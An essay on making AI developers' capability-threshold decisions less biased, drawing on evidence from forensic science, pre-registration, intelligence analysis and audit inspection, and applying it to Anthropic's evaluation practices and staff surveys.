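Dror and Charlton asked fingerprint examiners to look again at pairs of prints they had judged earlier in real cases, this time telling them that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17 percent of their judgments, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. That was only four judgments out of 24, and some might have changed anyway, because examiners sometimes reach a different conclusion when they judge the same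 prints twice.

Dror and Hampikian studied a mixed DNA sample from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain, and they concluded that another suspect's DNA could be in the mixture. Seventeen other analysts examined the same data without the case background. One agreed with the original conclusion, 12 excluded the suspect, and four called the sample inconclusive. Because the 17 also disagreed with one another, noise could explain part of the difference.

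*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showing an influence of confirmation bias. However, it is easier to show that context sways examiners than to show that hiding it makes them more accurate, and some critics argue that context helps.

*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives a test for what information to hide from examiners. Information is relevant to an examiner's task if it changes how likely the observed marks are, assuming either that the prints match or that they don't. A curved surface can distort a print, so the examiner should know about it. A confession should be hidden because it changes only how likely the suspect seems to be guilty.

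An examiner who uses the confession anyway can cause a jury to count it twice. Suppose the confession should multiply the odds of guilt by 4 and the fingerprint should multiply them by 5, so that together they multiply the odds by 20. If the examiner lets the confession raise the reported strength of the fingerprint from 5 to 20, a jury that also hears about the confession will multiply the odds by 80. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a related analysis by Thompson, in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person.

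The same could happen in a capability evaluation. If a grader marks an answer down because the previous model was weak, that model's result will be counted twice, because the officer who makes the final decision will also use it.

To prevent this, a developer could mix answers from the new model, an older model and human experts, and remove the labels before grading. Graders looking for errors in a laboratory protocol don't need to know who wrote it. Graders may still recognise a model's style, so the developer should ask them to guess, after grading each answer, whether a model wrote it. If half of 50 answers came from a model, a grader who was only guessing would get 32 or more right about 3 percent of the time. A higher score would suggest that the blinding had failed. The main cost is paying experts to write the human answers.

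Anthropic's September exercise on crop protection came close to this, since graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. But every team used the model, so the exercise didn't compare work done with and without it.

### Revealing information in stages

An examiner sometimes needs the biasing information at some point. A DNA analyst, for example, has to compare the crime-scene sample with the suspect's profile. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the profile. Any later change to the interpretation is also recorded.

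A developer could measure how much its draft conclusions influence reviewers by showing them the raw test results, then the last risk report, then the draft conclusion, and asking at each stage for the probability that the model crosses the threshold. If a reviewer's estimate fell from 8 percent to 5 percent after the risk report, the reviewer might be making sensible use of earlier evidence. A further fall to 3 percent after the draft conclusion would be harder to justify if the draft contained no new evidence or argument. The procedure would take each reviewer perhaps an extra hour.

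Some physicists hide a result from themselves by having software add a secret number to the measurement. They remove the number only after deciding which data to discard and which corrections to make. Because they don't know the true result while making these decisions, they can't stop looking for mistakes once it looks right. Physicists adopted the method because the reasoning behind it is convincing, not because a trial had compared blinded teams with unblinded ones.

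Blind analysis would suit measurements of AI progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Before the team chose its main analysis, a colleague could have multiplied the recent rate of progress by a secret factor, so that the team wouldn't know which choice favoured which conclusion. This would have taken very little effort, but it wouldn't have hidden everything, because METR's staff had also interviewed employees who had opinions about the answer.

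### Committing to a rule before the results

The most striking evidence for pre-registration comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered the main outcome in advance for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

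Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the two successes are not among these 12, researchers free to choose their main outcome afterward could have reported success in 14 of the 25 trials, or 56 percent, almost the same as the earlier 57 percent.

This doesn't prove that registration caused the drop, because anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, so a shift to tougher comparisons probably doesn't explain the drop. But regulators had been approving fewer new heart drugs since about 1998, and researchers may have been running out of effective treatments to test.

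The earlier trials also relied more on measures such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival. But the drop remains among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. By our rough sorting, seven of 13 such trials found a benefit before 2000, and one of 21 did afterward.

Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers but only 44 percent of 71 registered reports.

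Researchers may choose to write registered reports for ideas they doubt. Many of the 71 registered reports repeated earlier studies, but even those that didn't had a success rate of only about 50 percent. The comparison papers may have been unusual too, because they came from a search for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", according to the sampling plan in *Positive result rates in psychology*. Poor quality in the registered reports is a less likely explanation for the difference in success rates. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than similar ordinary papers.

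Pre-registration without advance review has a weaker record. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 others on related topics and found that the pre-registered studies did not have a lower rate of positive results. However, they typically had larger samples, which detect real effects more often, and the additional true positives could have hidden a drop in false positives. Two earlier comparisons did find lower rates for pre-registered studies (64 percent against 79 percent, and 48 percent against 66 percent), but both included some registered reports, which are reviewed in advance.

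A developer might therefore need someone else to approve its plan and check that it was followed. Before testing, the developer would write down which tests it would run, how it would analyse the results and what result would count as crossing the threshold, then give a dated copy to an outside evaluator. For the crop exercise, it could have decided that generalists scoring within half a grade of specialists would be evidence of crossing, a specialist lead of more than a full grade would be evidence against it, and anything in between would be unclear. Writing the plan might take a few days, and the developer would sometimes have to act on a result it didn't believe.

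A developer without a plan has many chances to find a reassuring answer. Suppose a model is over the threshold, but each of five defensible analyses has a 30 percent chance of putting it below. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one put it below would be 83 percent. Analyses of the same data usually agree more than independent ones would, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 30 percent.

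Anthropic already uses part of this approach. It stated marks for its April biology trials but not for its June trials with people, and its policy sets a factor of two for AI research. The wording of a condition can still change when its number is fixed. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". This condition is harder to meet than the policy's because it leaves out expected progress and seems to require AI alone to account for the doubling.

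### Averaging independent estimates

The experiment with the four invented tribes, in which the analysis of competing hypotheses failed to help British intelligence analysts, also produced evidence for a simpler remedy. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, corrected and combined the 50 analysts' answers after they had given them. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to an average of 154 percent among those who used any method and 177 percent among those who used the technique. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's numbers to add up to 100, changing them as little as possible, and then averaged them:

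| | Average error in each probability |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 23 points |
| Adjusted to add up to 100 percent | 15 points |
| Adjusted, then averaged across all 50 analysts | 9 points |

Together, the two steps removed 61 percent of the error. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

Part of this improvement has nothing to do with expertise. The correct probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, so answering 25 percent for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points on average. Averaging pulls random answers toward 25 percent, and Mandel and colleagues found that this reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also helped the analysts put the tribes in the right order, which it didn't do for random answers.

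The adjustment step would probably help less with a threshold decision, which has only two possible answers. When the analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities already added up to nearly 100 percent. But a developer should be careful about splitting the question, because the analysts gave the individual tribes a much higher total than the two broader groups. If evaluators separately estimate Anthropic's two routes to automated AI research, adding up their answers could exaggerate the danger.

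Three evaluators could each read the evidence and write down the probability that a model crosses the threshold, before seeing a draft or talking to one another. The developer would publish all three probabilities and their average. Anthropic wrote that it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons "with some uncertainty", which could mean a 6 percent or a 40 percent chance of being wrong. Two more people would have to read the file. Averaging won't remove a bias that all three share, so at least one should come from outside the company.

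Structured expert elicitation lets experts discuss a question while keeping their judgments independent. In one common form, experts make private estimates, see everyone's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons for their differences, and then make second private estimates, which the organiser averages. Another version gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Evaluators could get some of the feedback they usually lack by predicting the results of tests that nobody has run yet. However, someone who is good at predicting test scores may still be poor at judging danger.

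The benefits of combining opinions can also be exaggerated. One study reported that a prediction market inside the American intelligence agencies was substantially more accurate than conventional analysis. Mandel (2019) advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of both this result and the wisdom of the crowd as its explanation, though he recommends averaging opinions.

### Measuring noise

A developer can find out how much its decisions depend on who makes them by giving several people the same file. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) describes an exercise in which underwriters at an insurance company separately set prices for the same invented customers. The typical gap between two underwriters was 55 percent of their average price, as when one set $9,500 and the other $16,700. Executives had expected a gap of about 10 percent.

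An AI developer could give five evaluators the complete evidence on an old model and ask each for the probability that it crosses the dangerous capability threshold. If they answered 2, 3, 4, 12 and 30 percent, a developer with a 5 percent cutoff would know that choosing a different evaluator could reverse the decision. At two days each, the exercise would take ten person-days, and repeating it once a year would probably be enough.

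The evaluators should be people who don't remember the original decision. The exercise measures only disagreement, so five people with the same bias would get a good result. The threshold decisions discussed earlier did not include this measurement, although the chemists' disagreement over Mythos 5.1 suggests it would be worth making.

### Having to justify a judgment

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on accountability and found that it helps only under certain conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their conclusions. People should not know the audience's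 views, as Moore and colleagues also argued. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where the audience has no power over anyone's career.

In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993), Kennedy argued that accountability should reduce biases caused by too little effort but not those caused by what people have in mind. Business students in her experiment gave too much weight to the evidence they saw last, and having to justify their judgments reduced this bias. The auditors didn't show it even without accountability. If Kennedy is right and selective accessibility explains anchoring, accountability probably won't reduce anchoring much. Accountability can also make people too timid. Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts were underconfident in their forecasts, especially where the pressure to justify themselves was probably greatest.

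Anthropic's evaluators write for a Responsible Scaling Officer whose past decisions they can read, so they can guess what the officer will accept. A developer could instead tell its evaluators at the start that a reviewer, chosen later from a panel, will question them about their method. The reviewer wouldn't know the proposed verdict at first and would ask what evidence would have changed the evaluators' minds. This might take a day of the reviewer's time and half a day of the evaluators' time.

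Some of Anthropic's rules fit Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. It also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. The people who decide on a risk report see colleagues' criticism of it before deciding, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see it afterward. But the yearly review doesn't cover whether the decisions were right, and it may come months after them.

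### Inspection and rotation

American regulators have inspected the auditors of public companies since the reforms that followed Enron's collapse, but some foreign governments kept the inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses this difference to compare auditors who could expect an inspection with those who couldn't. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, and the extra warnings could include false alarms.

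Inspection reports on auditors may be less useful to outsiders. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies choosing an auditor didn't seem to treat the reports as informative about quality. The regulator keeps some of its criticisms private, much as AI developers redact parts of evaluators' reports.

Rotating auditors has also had mixed results. China requires the partner in charge of an audit to change periodically. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors made clients correct their accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Departing partners may be more careful because they know a successor will soon read the file. In Italy, companies have to change the whole audit firm. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences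 of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years, probably because the new firm was still learning about the client.

These results favour changing the lead evaluator while keeping the rest of the team. A developer could announce that the lead will change after every third or fourth model, and that each new lead will begin by reviewing the previous decision. The new lead might need several weeks to learn the tests, and a small developer may not have enough qualified people.

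An outside inspector could also repeat a random sample of a developer's tests, as in the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat. If five of 200 results were seriously wrong, an inspector who repeated 20 tests would have about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the errors. That might be enough to deter carelessness, though the inspector would miss most individual mistakes. Repeating tests also wouldn't catch a bad interpretation of accurate results, which is a greater danger now that so many tests are saturated.

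Outside inspection of AI developers has grown quickly in 2026, and METR and other groups now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic's mandatory review can't catch a model that the company wrongly concludes is below the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has to obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that it has already concluded is over that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it hadn't done so for the August report. METR reviewed part of that report under a separate arrangement.

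External reviewers also receive the report within a week of the board and have about 30 days to comment, but the chief executive and the officer have already decided by then. Anthropic says it wants to move toward finishing external reviews before the board sees the report. Randomly choosing which "below" decisions to review would be another improvement, because the developer couldn't avoid scrutiny by deciding that a model is below the threshold.

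### Redesigning a 16-person survey

Anthropic's February survey of 16 staff is a good case for combining these measures. Its title referred to the safety level at stake, and its opening described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table about abilities the company didn't expect to see. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, a record of how long each person had used the model, and an answer format that either included a "less than 1 percent" option or let respondents enter any percentage.

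A redesigned survey could be titled "Model use survey" and ask, "What is the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that within three months this model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher?" The developer would change the job in the question to match its current threshold. Staff would answer privately before anyone circulated a draft conclusion.

If seven people answer 1 percent, four answer 2, two answer 5, one answers 10 and two answer 35, the average is 6.6 percent but the median is 2. A developer with a 5 percent cutoff could then get either verdict by choosing the statistic afterward, so it should record in advance which one it will use. The average reflects the high answers of two people who may have noticed something the others missed, but one careless answer can also change it a lot.

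Everyone would then get the same written follow-up, asking what job they had in mind and whether they wanted to change their answer. Suppose one of the people who said 35 percent had imagined an easier job and changes the answer to 5. If the developer had questioned only the two people with the highest answers, the average would now be 4.7 percent, just below the cutoff. But someone who answered 1 percent had wrongly assumed that the software around the model wouldn't improve, and changes the answer to 10. With both corrections, the average is 5.3 percent, which is above the cutoff.

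Nobody should trust such a small difference. With 16 answers this varied, the margin of error is more than 5 percentage points either way, and the developer would need about 64 people to halve it. The costs below are rough estimates that allow 15 minutes per person for the survey and 10 for the follow-up:

| Change | Estimated time | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording and percentages | 4 hours to write and try out | Results aren't comparable with earlier surveys |
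| Private answers before any draft | None | The draft has to wait |
| Statistic and cutoff recorded in advance | 8 hours | May trigger safeguards for a harmless model |
| Same follow-up for all 16 people | 3 hours | Some people will find it tedious |
| 48 more respondents | 20 hours | Some will know the model less well |
| Someone who can't see the percentages checks who misread the question | 5 hours | Staff have to explain their answers in writing |
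| Outsider approves the plan and checks the raw answers | 24 hours | The outsider needs access to confidential information |

The total is about 64 hours, less than two weeks of one person's time. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took about 27 person-weeks, based on the staffing Bot Mutiny reported. The outsider could also question staff about their reasoning, but managers shouldn't see who gave which answer.

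The new survey would remove several sources of bias, but it would not make staff better at judging AI. METR is especially sceptical of people's estimates of what better elicitation could achieve with a model they have hardly used. The developer could add two or three questions about tests it is about to run, to see whose predictions are accurate. Even then, the survey should be only one of several sources of evidence.

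### When the planned test stops working

AI developers have a serious objection to fixing rules in advance. A test that seems difficult when someone writes the plan may be saturated by the time the model arrives. Anthropic's policy states that AI is developing too quickly for the company to specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A rigid rule can also produce an absurd result, as the literal reading of the novel-weapons threshold would have done.

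Scientists have the same difficulty when an experiment doesn't go as planned. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, sees nothing wrong in principle with departing from a plan, as long as researchers list and discuss every change and explain how it affected the results.

Suppose a developer's plan counts a 300-fold speed-up on a test as evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, and the model achieves a 399-fold speed-up. The developer may have good reasons to believe that the test is saturated and no longer measures research ability. It could drop the test but still publish the original rule and the verdict under it, then explain why it dropped the test, when it made that decision, who approved it and how the verdict changed. Readers could then judge the explanation.

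Allowing exceptions brings back some of the danger that the plan was meant to remove. If the developer publishes them all, readers can at least check whether they nearly always favour the same verdict. The developer could also decide in advance to apply the safeguards if a test fails and it hasn't agreed on a replacement before seeing the results. The safeguards would then stay in place until it had better evidence. This would cause some false alarms, but also give the developer a strong reason to build harder tests before it needs them.
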